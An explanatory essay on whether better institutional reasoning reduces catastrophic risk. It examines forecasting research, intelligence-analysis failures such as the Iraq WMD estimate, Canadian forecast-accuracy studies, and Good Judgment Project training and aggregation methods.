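# Does better institutional reasoning reduce the risk of technological catastrophe?

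## What must be shown before better reasoning can be said to lower risk

Institutional reasoning means the procedures by which an organisation turns evidence into judgments and judgments into decisions. For example, a government's analysts estimate whether a foreign state has a weapon, and its ministers choose a response. In a company, engineers test a product and managers decide whether to ship it. To improve their reasoning, governments and some companies have run forecasting tournaments, in which people give probabilities for the same questions and the organisers score the forecasts against the outcomes. They have also taught analysts step-by-step methods meant to guard against bias and written standards that every report must meet.

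Interest in such methods comes partly from worry about technological catastrophe, meaning very large harm from the failure, misuse or uncontrolled behaviour of a technology. An engineered virus or an advanced AI system might do such harm the first time something goes wrong, so the people in charge have to judge the danger beforehand. The natural inference from better judgment to fewer disasters has several steps, and researchers have tested some of them far more than others.

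### The case for better institutional decisions

*Improving decision making in key institutions* (first published in 2017, last revised in 2023), a guide from the careers non-profit 80,000 Hours, sets out the case for better institutional reasoning in full. It argues that a fairly small number of government agencies, powerful companies and groups working with risky technologies play an outsized part in managing the largest dangers, so even a small gain in their competence could matter a great deal. An agency that reasons better about pandemics may also reason better about war or AI. Few people work on the problem, and 80,000 Hours guesses that between 100 and 1,000 work full-time on the approaches it likes best.

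The psychologists Mandel and Tetlock (2018) argue in *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence* that intelligence agencies need only make a trillion-dollar mistake slightly less likely to justify research budgets in the millions. For example, cutting the chance of a trillion-dollar loss by one in a hundred thousand is worth ten million dollars. But research on analysts' judgment makes such a mistake less likely only if somebody acts on the better judgment.

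80,000 Hours says that the people it consulted disagree a lot about what to work on, and that forecasters have made most of their progress on well-defined questions about the near future. Nobody has yet shown that forecasters can reliably do much better than chance on vaguer questions more than a few years out. 80,000 Hours also says it knows little about the extent to which better forecasts improve decisions in practice, especially in large institutions, and it suspects that getting past bureaucratic barriers may matter more than inventing better techniques.

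Some of 80,000 Hours' other doubts concern which career a person should choose. If forecasting methods were so useful, firms should already have adopted them for profit, and that few have is some evidence against the methods. 80,000 Hours replies that US gambling law has held back prediction markets, and that decisions seem worst where stakes are highest and outcomes least familiar. Someone convinced that one particular risk is the most urgent might also do more good by working on it directly. These are fair objections to a career plan, but the admission about forecasts and decisions is more serious because it concerns whether the method works at all.

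A newer version of the case, 80,000 Hours' *Using AI to enhance societal decision making* (September 2025), shifts the focus to AI tools for checking facts, forecasting, and helping rival parties negotiate or verify agreements. In past failures, it says, people sometimes misunderstood the facts or failed to foresee trouble, and at other times knew about a problem but did too little or failed to coordinate. Better forecasts help with the first kind of failure, but not when a government ignores climate scientists for decades, which is one of the examples 80,000 Hours gives. The organisation also warns that this work could backfire, since developing AI systems that forecast well might improve the planning abilities that make AI dangerous.

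### Four links between a procedure and less harm

The claim that a procedure lowers risk contains four separate claims:

1. The procedure makes judgments more accurate.
2. The judgments reach the people who decide.
3. Those people decide differently because of them.
4. Less harm follows.

Accuracy is the easiest of these to test. A researcher needs questions whose answers will become known, a group that uses the procedure, a comparable group that works without it, and a scoring rule fixed in advance. The National Research Council's *Intelligence Analysis for Tomorrow* (2011) adds that researchers should test methods in circumstances as close as possible to those analysts face.

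*Better Together* (Marcoci, Burgman and colleagues, 2019) separates two requirements for showing that reports have become better reasoned. Assessors reading the same report must give it similar marks, since the marks are otherwise meaningless, and high marks must reflect good reasoning. Whether well-reasoned reports make more accurate predictions then has to be tested separately, because even years of rising marks would not show that an agency's predictions had become more accurate.

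Showing that a judgment reached the people who decide mostly requires records of who received it, when, in what words, and whether the choice was still open. The judgment must also be relevant to their decision. *Two directions for research on forecasting and decision making*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that a forecasting tournament needs questions precise enough to score, while many important decisions depend on long-range and fairly abstract questions. A decision-maker may not see how an accurate answer to the precise question bears on the vague one. The other obstacle the essay names is time. Researchers have measured how much the best forecasting methods improve accuracy, but hardly anyone has measured how long they take, so a manager cannot tell whether the gain is worth the time.

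To show that a judgment, such as a forecast, changed a decision, a researcher has to know what people would have chosen without it. Asking them afterwards is weak evidence, since people who have already made up their minds will readily cite a report that agrees with them. It is better to give the forecast to some decision-makers at random and withhold it from others, or at least to have people write down their choice before and after seeing it. The choice also has to lead to action. In their research plan for this field, Moss, Clayton and Green use a list from decision professionals of six parts of a good decision, which starts with framing the question and ends with commitment to action. Gathering information and reasoning soundly are only two of the six. They considered it an open question whether any intervention reliably improves institutional decisions at scale.

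Harm is the hardest to measure. It requires comparing the number of bad outcomes with a credible estimate of how many would have happened without the better reasoning. Technologies, regulations and staff all change over the same years, and any of these changes might explain a fall in harm. Even if better reasoning changes a decision, the world may be no safer, as when one company withholds a dangerous product and a rival sells the same thing a month later. Catastrophes are also too rare for this kind of comparison, so investigators often use precursor events, the near misses and minor failures that share causes with a disaster and happen often enough to count.

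Success at one of these steps is no evidence of success at the next, because each step involves different people (analysts, then messengers, then managers) with different incentives, and different things can go wrong. Failure is a little more informative. If a procedure doesn't make judgments more accurate, it cannot reduce harm that way, though it might in another. For example, a slow safety review could prevent accidents by delaying launches until engineers find the fault.

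### A worked example

Suppose companies in an industry plan 20 dangerous releases, each of which will cause one serious harm unless someone prevents it. Reviewers detect 60 percent of these releases and warn managers, who act on half of the warnings. Acting prevents the harm 70 percent of the time. These numbers are invented, but the same calculation applies to other numbers. If there are N dangerous releases, reviewers detect a fraction d of them, managers act on a fraction a of the warnings, and acting prevents the harm in a fraction p of those cases, then N × (1 − d × a × p) harms remain.

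| | Detected | Acted on | Prevented | Harms remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 12 | 6 | 4.2 | 15.8 |
| Detection raised to 80 percent | 16 | 8 | 5.6 | 14.4 |
| Action raised to 90 percent | 12 | 10.8 | 7.6 | 12.4 |

Better detection lowers harm by 9 percent. If detection stays the same but managers act on nine warnings in ten, harm falls by 21 percent. Even with perfect detection, 13 harms would remain if managers still ignored half the warnings.

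The comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of improving action, because the table raises action by 40 percentage points and detection by only 20. An extra percentage point of action prevents 0.084 harms, close to the 0.07 prevented by an extra point of detection. The example does show that the value of improving one rate depends on the others. With action at 50 percent and prevention at 70 percent, only about a third of any gain in detection becomes a gain in harms prevented. A trial that measured detection alone could correctly report a large rise, from 60 to 80 percent, without showing that the effect on harm was much smaller.

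Raising the detection rate may also lower the rate at which managers act. Suppose reviewers reach 80 percent detection by issuing many more warnings, including many false ones, and managers grow tired and act on 37.5 percent of detections instead of 50. Then 16 detections lead to 6 actions, the same number as before.

The rate of action combines two of the four links. A rate of 50 percent could mean that 80 percent of warnings reach somebody with the power to stop a release, and that those people act on 62.5 percent of the warnings they receive. It could also mean that every warning reaches them and they disregard half. A better reporting line would be part of the remedy in the first case but useless in the second.

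### How to score a judgment

A reviewer can detect every dangerous release by flagging everything, so the detection rate alone is a poor measure of skill. The National Research Council committee recommends signal detection theory for this reason. When two people give different warnings from the same evidence, the theory can be used to tell whether one understands the situation better or is only more willing to raise the alarm. Forecasting research uses a few other measures for similar purposes.

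The base rate is how often an event occurs in a set of comparable past cases, which forecasters call the reference class. If 10 of 100 earlier releases proved dangerous, the base rate is 10 percent. The rate depends on which class is chosen. If 40 of those 100 releases shared a design with the new one, and 8 of the 40 proved dangerous, the base rate for that narrower class is 20 percent.

The Brier score is the average squared difference between forecast probabilities and outcomes, where an outcome is 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives an event an 80 percent chance scores 0.04 (0.2 squared) if it happens and 0.64 (0.8 squared) if it does not. A forecaster who always answers 50 percent scores 0.25 regardless of the outcomes.

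Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events occur. An analyst who gives many events a 70 percent chance is well calibrated at that level if about 70 in 100 of them occur, and overconfident if only 50 in 100 do.

Discrimination is how well forecasts separate events that happen from events that do not. A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated without discriminating at all. If 10 of 100 releases are dangerous, a reviewer who gives every release a 10 percent chance of being dangerous is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.09, but the forecasts do not help anyone choose which release to stop. Another reviewer gives a 40 percent chance to each of 20 releases, of which 8 prove dangerous, and 2.5 percent to each of the other 80, of which 2 do. This reviewer is just as well calibrated and has a better score, 0.0675. The improvement comes entirely from discrimination,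 and a manager can use these forecasts to decide which releases to examine first.

Measures such as the Brier score work less well as events become rarer. Suppose one release in 1,000 is catastrophic. A reviewer who gives every release a zero chance of catastrophe gets a Brier score of 0.001, where 0 is perfect. A second reviewer gives the catastrophic release a 20 percent chance and each of the others 2 percent. That reviewer scores about 0.00104, slightly worse, despite giving the catastrophic release ten times the probability of any other. Anyone choosing between them on the score alone would pick the first reviewer, although only the second identified the most dangerous release.

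### Why intelligence agencies supply most of the evidence

Much of the research on these questions concerns intelligence agencies, chiefly American ones, and it grew out of two failures. On 11 September 2001 hijackers killed nearly 3,000 people in the United States, and critics said the agencies should have seen the attack coming. In October 2002 the agencies issued *Iraq's Continuing Programs for Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2002), a National Intelligence Estimate, which is a document that sums up the views of all of them. They judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, had probably stocked between 100 and 500 metric tons of chemical agents, and would probably have a nuclear weapon within the decade if left unchecked. They held the judgment on chemical and biological weapons with high confidence, according to a defence of the estimate reprinted by ProCon, a reference site on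 public controversies.

The United States invaded Iraq in March 2003 and searched the country for weapons of mass destruction. The WMD Commission, appointed by the president, compared the prewar estimate with what the searchers found. Its *Case Study* concluded that "[t]hese assessments were all wrong."

A wrong answer does not by itself prove bad reasoning. A perfectly calibrated analyst who says "90 percent" will be wrong one time in ten, so a single case cannot show whether an analyst is well calibrated. The commissioners understood this and did not blame analysts for suspecting that Iraq had kept its weapons, given its record of using and hiding them. They blamed analysts for becoming so sure of it that they were in effect demanding proof that the weapons did not exist. For example, most agencies took the high-strength aluminium tubes Iraq had been buying to be parts for uranium centrifuges.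 The tubes matched, in size and material, those in rockets Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996, but when Iraq said that the tubes were for rockets, analysts treated the explanation as a cover story.

Specialists at the US Department of Energy had judged the tubes poorly suited to centrifuges, and the State Department's intelligence bureau thought they were much more likely meant for artillery rockets. The searchers later reached the same conclusion about rockets. Both views appeared in the estimate, so the document sent to decision-makers already contained a better judgment on that point.

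Other judgments were lost or altered before they reached policymakers. Nearly everything the agencies believed about mobile biological weapons plants came from one informant, code-named Curveball, who was making it up. Serious doubts about him surfaced inside the agencies between the estimate's release and Secretary of State Colin Powell's presentation of the case to the United Nations. The WMD Commission found that nobody passed these doubts on to Powell, who was trying at the time to strip weak material from his speech.

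The public received a firmer text than officials did. The classified estimate opens with "We judge that Iraq has continued" its weapons programmes, while the unclassified version, the CIA's *Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs* (2002), opens with "Iraq has continued". The Australian Parliament's *A comparison of the Key Judgements of the NIE Document* marks such differences throughout.

The estimate's effect on the decision itself is much less certain. AFIO (2014), an association of former US intelligence officers, notes that the White House limited the commission's inquiry to the agencies' failures and excluded the actions of policymakers, so the commission did not settle the question. 80,000 Hours opened the announcement of its guide, *New problem profile*, with the Iraq example and blamed an ambiguous phrase, "highly probable", which policymakers took for near-certainty. That phrase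 does not appear in the estimate's key judgments, where the agencies wrote without qualification that "Baghdad has chemical and biological weapons". 80,000 Hours also reports a rival view, that the government had already decided to invade and that this decision shaped the intelligence. If so, a more accurate estimate might have changed nothing. Some scholars argue more broadly that policymakers cause most intelligence failures. Iraq, the case most often used to argue for better analysis, is therefore a doubtful example of analysis driving a decision.

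Congress acted before the commission had reported. The Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs' *Senate Report 108-359* (2004) explains that the Senate bill that came before the final law aimed to adapt an organisation built for the Cold War to fight terrorism. In December, Congress passed the *Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004* (2004), which created a Director of National Intelligence to oversee all the agencies. Three of its sections deal with reasoning. The Director must ensure that agencies conduct "alternative analysis" where appropriate, which in practice means having a team argue against the prevailing conclusion. The Director must also name someone whom analysts can approach about bias or political pressure. A person or office not involved in writing reports must regularly review them.

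For that last duty, the US Code's *Assignment of responsibilities relating to analytic integrity* directs reviewers to check whether a report drew on all available sources, described how reliable they were, expressed its uncertainty properly, kept assumptions apart from evidence and considered alternatives where appropriate. The Iraq estimate could fairly have been criticized on every item, but the list doesn't include whether past judgments turned out to be right. Congress required agencies to reason in an approved way, assuming that accuracy would follow, and the Director then turned the requirement into written analytic standards.

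Mandel and Tetlock argue that intelligence agencies, first in the United States and then in other countries, adopted techniques for meeting these demands because influential insiders endorsed them and nobody wanted to fall behind, with hardly any tests of whether they worked. The agencies later began to pay for experiments through their own research body, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, whose projects included large forecasting tournaments. Intelligence work suits this kind of research because analysts constantly judge whether events will happen within months, and researchers can wait and score those judgments. Mandel and Tetlock warn that a method that wins a tournament may still do badly inside an agency, so they want trials there too.

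## How accurate government judgments are to begin with

To tell whether a new method has improved its forecasts, an agency has to know how accurate they were before, and very few agencies do. *Assessing estimative accuracy*, a paper on American intelligence, points out that the agencies grade how well analysts write their reports and investigate famous mistakes, but have never systematically measured how often analysts' judgments are right. The few known failures are a poor sample of those judgments.

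Between 1955 and 1962, American officials wrote about 150 reviews of their own intelligence estimates and mostly judged them sound, but they didn't count right and wrong answers. Abbot Smith, who had been a senior official in the office that produced the estimates, admitted in *On the Accuracy of National Intelligence Estimates* that his answer was "usually vague and unconvincing" when people asked how accurate they were. He reckoned there were some 25,000 judgments to check. Many applied only under certain conditions, and many were so easy that a high score would have meant little. Researchers have since found ways around several of these problems.

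### Turning a report into a score

Most reports contain no numbers, and many are vague about what is supposed to happen. *Using inferred probabilities to measure the accuracy of imprecise forecasts* (Lehner, Michelson and colleagues, 2012) describes a way to score such reports. Someone first copies out each unconditional statement about the future, keeping close to the original wording. Several readers then write down the probability they think the report conveys, regardless of their own views, and the researchers average their answers. Other people, who have seen neither the report nor the probabilities, find out whether each event happened. The averaged probabilities are then scored against the outcomes, as with any other forecast.

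The researchers tried this on 14 documents, including a 2007 National Intelligence Estimate on Iraq's stability. The results for three of its forecasts were as follows.

| Forecast | Readers' probabilities | Did it happen? | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syria will give safe haven to exiled Iraqi Baathists | 90, 95 and 70 percent | Yes; yes | 0.15 |
| Outsiders will not be a major driver of violence in Iraq | 80 and 85 percent (one reader gave no answer) | No; don't know | 0.83 |
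| Turkey will eliminate a Kurdish group's safe haven in northern Iraq | 70, 30 and 50 percent | Yes; no | No score |

When two raters both gave a verdict, they agreed only 79 percent of the time. Rating errors tend to make forecasters look overconfident. If 75 of 100 events happened and raters are right 90 percent of the time, they will record about 70 as having happened, so an analyst who gave each event a 75 percent chance will seem overconfident.

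The scores are also distorted because authors mostly described events they thought likely. Even the events that never happened had an average inferred probability of 52 percent, which makes discrimination look poor however skilled the authors are. Lehner and colleagues therefore trust calibration more, where the gap between the inferred probabilities and the observed frequencies averaged 11 percentage points.

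Another approach is to rewrite a forecast so that anyone could judge whether it came true. Stastny and Lehner (2018), in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports*, did this with most of the 99 forecasts they took from 41 American reports. In their made-up example, a report warns of "widespread internal violence", and the question becomes whether fighting between two named groups will kill at least 100 of their members within a week. This question is easy to score, but the report could still be right if the answer is "no", because violence can spread in other ways.

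### The Canadian record

The largest body of scored intelligence forecasts comes from Canada. Alan Barnes, who directed the Middle East and Africa division of the government's Intelligence Assessment Secretariat, made scoring much easier by having his analysts use a fixed set of terms, each with a probability attached. "Very unlikely" meant 1 in 10, for example, and "almost certain" meant 9 in 10. His co-author David Mandel writes in the Canadian magazine Policy Options that the numbers stayed in the internal drafts and ministers' offices received only the words.

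Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, reviewed about six years of these drafts by 15 analysts. They found 3,881 judgments, of which 2,315 were unconditional forecasts. Of those forecasts, 1,943 had numerical probabilities, and 1,562 of these were clear enough for an outside expert to say whether the event had happened. They excluded 48 that were written by teams or missing other data, which left 1,514.

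The forecasts were very good. In 94 percent of cases the analyst had leaned the right way, and the Brier score was 0.074. To allow for how predictable the events were as a group, the researchers split this score into parts:

Brier score = uncertainty − discrimination + calibration error

0.074 = 0.240 − 0.182 + 0.016

The first term, 0.240, is the score of a forecaster who gives every event the same probability, the overall base rate. The analysts cut this by about three quarters by distinguishing events that would happen from those that would not, though imperfect calibration added a little back. By comparison, the best political experts in an earlier study by Philip Tetlock explained about a fifth of the variation in outcomes. Mandel warns against concluding from this that the intelligence services forecast better than the experts, because the two studies differed in too many ways.

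The limited error in the analysts' forecasts came mainly from underconfidence, meaning that their probabilities were closer to 50 percent than their knowledge warranted. They were more underconfident on forecasts that mattered more to policymakers. They were also more underconfident on harder forecasts, which was unexpected because people are usually overconfident about hard questions.

Senior analysts were better than junior ones at distinguishing events that would happen from events that would not. Given one event of each kind, picked at random, seniors had assigned the higher probability to the one that happened about 95 percent of the time, and juniors about 91 percent. This gap may reflect what analysts learn on the job, but it may also arise because weaker analysts leave or because seniors get different subjects. Seniors were no less underconfident than juniors.

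Smith had worried that such scores come from easy questions. Discrimination did fall on the forecasts that experts rated harder, but only from 97 to 91 percent on the same measure. In *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, Mandel and Barnes (2017) examined 3,622 forecasts expressed in words and again found good calibration, good discrimination and underconfidence. Key judgments, the ones a report presents as most important, were as accurate as the rest. Forecasts made with near-certainty discriminated worse than the others, though they should have discriminated best if easy questions were raising the average.

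The bigger problem in the second study is that the researchers could translate only 2,013 of the forecasts into probabilities, because the other 1,609, or 44 percent, used language that was too imprecise. Even if all of those counted as 50 percent forecasts, the whole set would still be far more accurate than guessing. But readers get little from a forecast if they can't tell what it means. Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts*, reviewed about ten years of this research and found the same accuracy and underconfidence whether or not the forecasts used numbers, though much of the accuracy was lost when readers interpreted the words themselves.

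Barnes studied a division he had run. He classed the analysts as senior or junior himself and reviewed the ratings of difficulty and importance. Experts from outside the division decided whether the events had happened, so his possible bias is less of a concern for the overall accuracy figure than for the comparisons between groups.

### Correcting forecasts afterwards

If an agency is consistently underconfident, it can push its probabilities outwards after the analysts have finished. Mandel and Barnes replaced each probability f with

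t = f^a / (f^a + (1 − f)^a)

where any a above 1 makes forecasts more extreme. The best value was 2.2, which turns 75 percent into about 92 percent. The average distance from perfect calibration fell from 12.7 percentage points to 4.2. A simpler version that used only the division's own nine scale points did nearly as well, at 4.6.

They chose 2.2 because it fitted these same forecasts, so the gain on new ones would probably be smaller. The formula also leaves the forecasts in the same order, so it wouldn't help a manager decide which danger to examine first. The simpler version has a worse drawback for anyone concerned with catastrophe, because it turns a 1 in 10 chance into zero. That improved the Canadian scores on average, but it would mean telling a minister that there was no chance of a disaster that could really happen and kill a great many people.

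Mandel and Barnes advise other agencies to study their own records before copying the correction. American forecasts about nuclear weapons show why. Miller (2021) examined close to 200 judgments, made between 1957 and 1966, about which countries wanted the bomb, and found nearly 80 percent of them correct. But according to the *Online Appendix for "Learning to Predict Proliferation"*, about half were right in 1957 and 1958, compared with 87 percent from 1960 onwards. Of the judgments that analysts stated as certainties, 6 of 14 proved correct in the early years and 29 of 31 later. Making the early forecasts more extreme would have made them much less accurate.

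Miller attributes the improvement in forecasts to the agencies learning from their mistakes. New spy satellites are a weaker explanation because they mostly watched countries other than those where forecasts improved, and analysts had not started using vaguer language. Whatever the cause, an agency that measured its accuracy in 1957 and introduced a new technique in 1959 would have seen a very large improvement and might well have credited the technique.

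### Overconfident officials

In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), the political scientist Jeffrey Friedman reached what looks like the opposite conclusion from the Canadian studies. He surveyed 1,894 officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners studying at four military colleges. Nearly three quarters were serving officers and the rest were civilians. They estimated the chance that each of 30 to 40 statements was true, such as that NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined.

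When the officials gave a statement a 90 percent chance of being true, it was true 57 percent of the time. When they were completely certain, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. Their average Brier score was 0.280, and 68 percent of them did worse than the 0.250 they would have got by answering "50 percent" to everything. The statements they thought more likely were true more often, so they did know something, but their overconfidence cancelled out the benefit.

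The officials also leaned towards believing whatever the question proposed. Friedman asked some of them for the chances that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS, and others for the chances of the reverse. Across 280 such pairs of questions, the two average answers added up to 110 percent, when they should total no more than 100. He suggests that the same tendency may have worsened the mistake over Iraq's aluminium tubes, because analysts were judging whether Iraq had a nuclear programme instead of comparing the tubes' possible uses.

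In some sessions, Friedman also gave about half of the officials, chosen at random, a short text before they began. It explained that earlier participants had been badly overconfident and included a graph of their results. The officials who received it spent about two minutes on it. Their average Brier score was 0.274, compared with 0.291 for those who had not seen it, and about nine tenths of the improvement came from giving less extreme answers.

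Friedman takes this as a sign that overconfidence is fairly easy to treat, but that may be too optimistic. The trained group still scored worse than people who answered "50 percent" every time, and because each official took only one survey, nobody knows whether the effect lasted even a week. The training taught caution, which helps overconfident people but would probably have made Barnes's analysts less accurate, since they weren't overconfident.

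### How both findings can be true

The Canadian analysts were specialists, most with postgraduate degrees, writing about regions they followed for a living. Friedman's officials were mainly mid-career officers answering quick questions on a wide range of subjects, and he describes his results as a measure of intuition. His questions were harder for the officials than the analysts' forecasts were for the analysts, and people are usually overconfident on hard questions. The officials mostly judged facts rather than forecasts, but that doesn't seem to explain much of the difference, since they were even more overconfident on the few questions about the future.

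Review may also have affected how confident the forecasts were. A Canadian forecast began with one analyst, but a manager checked it and other experts usually commented before it went out, so it was closer to the organisation's view than to any one person's. Mandel and Barnes think that having to defend forecasts to sceptical readers made analysts cautious, which would explain why they were most underconfident on important questions. Friedman thinks organisational review may have overcorrected a natural overconfidence. He also warns that groups of like-minded people can make one another more extreme.

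This is plausible, but neither study tested it. An agency could test it with little effort by recording each analyst's own probability before the manager sees it and comparing it with the probability in the finished report.

A government's reports can be well calibrated even when the officials making decisions are badly overconfident, so it matters whether an auditor measures the reports or the officials' own judgments. Friedman notes that senior officials often rely on intuition without reading careful reports, and he cites the Bush administration's assumption that it could easily stabilise Iraq after the invasion.

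### Events missing from the record

Researchers can score only the forecasts that somebody wrote down, so their scores leave out events that nobody forecast. In a 1958 review of American estimates on the Soviet Union, Smith found most of the hundreds of judgments sound, but one of the three worst errors he listed was that the agencies had given no hint that the 1956 upheavals in eastern Europe were possible. An auditor can partly make up for this gap by listing the major events of a period and checking how many appeared in any earlier report.

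Secrecy also limits the evidence, because many of the most important judgments remain classified. Friedman says that American agencies have resisted collecting data on accuracy because it might expose analysts to too much criticism. An agency with a bad record also has less reason to let researchers in. The Canadian division volunteered, under a director who was already scoring its judgments, and may well have been more accurate than most.

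A forecaster can also get a bad score because the government acted on a warning of an attack and prevented it. Analysts have raised this objection with MITRE, the American research organisation where Lehner worked. They have also complained that a useful early warning has to go out before anyone can be confident in it. Judging an agency purely on its Brier score would give analysts a reason to withhold warnings until it was too late.

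The records are least informative about rare disasters. An average Brier score gives a missed war the same weight as a missed cabinet reshuffle. Mandel and Barnes found that analysts discriminated about as well on important forecasts as on lesser ones, but the analysts' scale had no values between zero and 1 in 10, so they could not distinguish a danger of 1 in 20 from one of 1 in 2,000. More data of the same kind would help only slowly. If all 1,514 Canadian forecasts had concerned separate one-in-a-thousand dangers, one or two would be expected to come true in six years, far too few to show whether the analysts had the odds right.

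## Choosing, training and combining forecasters

The Canadian records show how accurately one group of analysts forecast, but finding out what makes people forecast better requires experiments. The largest were part of a forecasting tournament run from 2011 to 2015 by the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), the American intelligence agencies' research body. Five university-based teams recruited their own forecasters and submitted daily probabilities for the same questions, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office as Italy's prime minister before 1 January 2012. Each team could gather and combine its forecasts however it liked.

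The Good Judgment Project, a team led by the psychologists Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock, won the tournament. It also used the tournament to run experiments, randomly assigning forecasters to different kinds of training and ways of working. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) reports on the first two years, which covered 199 questions. The questions stayed open for 102 days on average, and forecasters could revise their answers as often as they wished.

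The 2,246 people who started the first year were volunteers with university degrees, mostly American and mostly male. They earned $150 for answering enough questions, regardless of accuracy. About 650 of them traded in prediction markets, where people buy and sell contracts that pay out if an event happens, so that the price serves as a probability. The rest took part in a prediction poll, where they stated probabilities directly and a formula combined them.

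### Less than an hour of training

In the first year, some people in the poll had no training, and others took one of two courses lasting about 45 minutes. Scenario training taught people to imagine more possible futures and to check that their probabilities added up. Probability training covered starting from a base rate, averaging several estimates and watching for overconfidence. Both courses improved accuracy for the rest of the year, and probability training helped more.

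The project continued training people for all four years. Its researchers later compared people who had probability training with people who had none, including only those who worked alone and answered more than 30 questions in a year.

| Year | Trained | Untrained | Improvement in Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011–12 | 119 | 152 | 10 percent |
| 2012–13 | 205 | 194 | 12 percent |
| 2013–14 | 97 | 116 | 6 percent |
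| 2014–15 | 131 | 102 | 7 percent |

These gains are modest, but the training never took more than an hour. The first-year figures may slightly overstate its benefit. Trained people tended to answer fewer questions that year, so fewer of them passed the 30-question mark, and those who did may have been unusually keen. However, Mellers and colleagues included nearly everyone in their own analysis and still found a clear benefit.

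In the fourth year, trained forecasters could tick boxes to show which of ten principles they had used in a forecast. Forecasts that used base rates were more accurate than the rest. Those that used principles about politics, such as working out what the most powerful people want, were not detectably more accurate. Forecasts that drew on post-mortems were less accurate, probably because people hold post-mortems after getting something wrong. The forecasters chose which principles to use, so this doesn't prove that using base rates caused the greater accuracy, but it is the best clue to what a short course should teach.

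Trained people did not spend longer on the task. In the fourth year they reported spending 3.7 hours a week on it, compared with 4.1 for untrained people. Taking part in an earlier year made no clear difference to accuracy, so practice alone seems a poor substitute for training.

### Working in teams

The project also varied how much contact forecasters had with one another. Some worked alone, either with or without seeing the spread of other people's forecasts. Others joined teams of up to 25, who shared articles and criticised one another's reasoning on a website. Psychologists had reasons to expect teams to do either better or worse than people working alone. People working separately make different mistakes, which tend to cancel out in an average. Team members can pool what they know, but they may also talk one another into the same error.

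Teams did best, and people who saw nobody else's forecasts did worst. The scores below are from the second year and use the original Brier scale, which runs from 0 to 2 because it adds the error on "yes" to the error on "no". For a yes-or-no question, these scores are twice as large as the Brier scores given so far, and someone who always answers "50 percent" scores 0.5.

| | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
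|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Alone, trained | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| In a team, untrained | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| In a team, trained | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

In the middle two weeks, training lowered the error of people working alone by 8 percent. Untrained people in teams had 18 percent less error than untrained people working alone, and trained people in teams had 28 percent less. Teams may have benefited partly from instruction, since the project taught their members how to explain their forecasts and criticise one another's constructively. Members who commented more were also somewhat more accurate.

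An agency may not get the same benefit by telling its analysts to work in groups. The volunteers had no boss in the team and no career at stake, so they could disagree without the risk an analyst takes in contradicting a senior colleague. A leaderboard also showed them how accurate they were.

### Superforecasters

After the first year, the project took the five best forecasters from each of its 12 experimental groups, roughly the top 2 percent, put them in five elite teams and called them superforecasters. They did not slip back towards the average in the second year, as they would have if their success had been mostly luck. In the middle weeks their error was 32 percent lower than that of trained people in ordinary teams.

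It is harder to say how much of this came from grouping superforecasters together. Mellers and colleagues describe no comparison group of equally good forecasters who kept working alone or in ordinary teams. Superforecasters also worked much harder than anyone else, making 7.8 forecasts per question, against 1.6 in ordinary teams, and answering 95 questions each, against 61. The project averaged scores over every day a question stayed open, so people who revised their forecasts promptly after news had an advantage. The researchers found that training and teamwork still helped after allowing for how early and how often people forecast, but they reported no such check for superforecasters.

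An organisation can find its best forecasters by testing people or by looking at their track records. In the first two years, better forecasters scored higher on tests of intelligence and open-mindedness. But over all four years, ability, motivation, training and practice together explained only 10 to 20 percent of the differences in accuracy between people. *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, a study of two seasons of a geopolitical tournament, also found that intelligence predicted accuracy, and that accurate forecasters tended to stay accurate. To use track records, an organisation has to ask many people a lot of short-range questions and wait for the outcomes, which few organisations have done.

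Good forecasters still miss surprises. One question in the first year was whether a confrontation involving government forces in the South or East China Sea would kill at least one civilian before the end of 2011. The best forecasters began at the base rate of about 20 percent and lowered their estimates as quiet months went by. On 11 December a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams scored 1.44, where 2 is the worst possible score, and untrained people working alone did better, at 1.31. Lowering the estimate as time ran out was reasonable, so this one score is weak evidence of how well the teams reasoned.

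### From many forecasts to one

The project's best formula gave more weight to some forecasters and to recent forecasts, then pushed the combined probability away from 50 percent. In an example that ignores the forecasts' dates, three forecasters give an event probabilities of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8.

1. Convert each probability p into log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). The results are 0.41, 0.85 and 1.39.
2. Average them. With equal weights the mean is 0.88, which converts back to a probability of about 0.71.
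3. Multiply the mean by a number greater than 1, which researchers call extremizing. Doubling it gives 1.76, or a probability of about 0.85.

In general, if forecaster i has weight wᵢ and the weights add up to 1, the combined probability is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−aL)), where L = Σ wᵢ ln(pᵢ / (1 − pᵢ))

and a is the extremizing number. If the forecaster who said 0.8 has the best record and counts double, the probability rises to 0.73 before extremizing and 0.88 after it.

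The combined forecast can reasonably be more confident than any of the three forecasters, because each may know something the others don't. Suppose that all three started from even odds and then found separate pieces of evidence. Someone who had all the evidence would multiply their odds together (1.5 × 2.33 × 4 = 14) and reach a probability of 0.93, which is the same as setting a to 3. If all three had read the same newspaper article instead, there would be no extra evidence and a should be 1. Real groups fall in between, so the organisers have to choose a based on what worked on earlier questions.

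Extremizing is the same calculation that Mandel and Barnes used to correct the Canadian analysts' underconfidence, but here it corrects a problem caused by averaging. Although the tournament's forecasters were somewhat overconfident as individuals, their average was too cautious because averaging doesn't account for people having different evidence. Superforecasters gain little from extremizing because they share most of what they know with their teammates.

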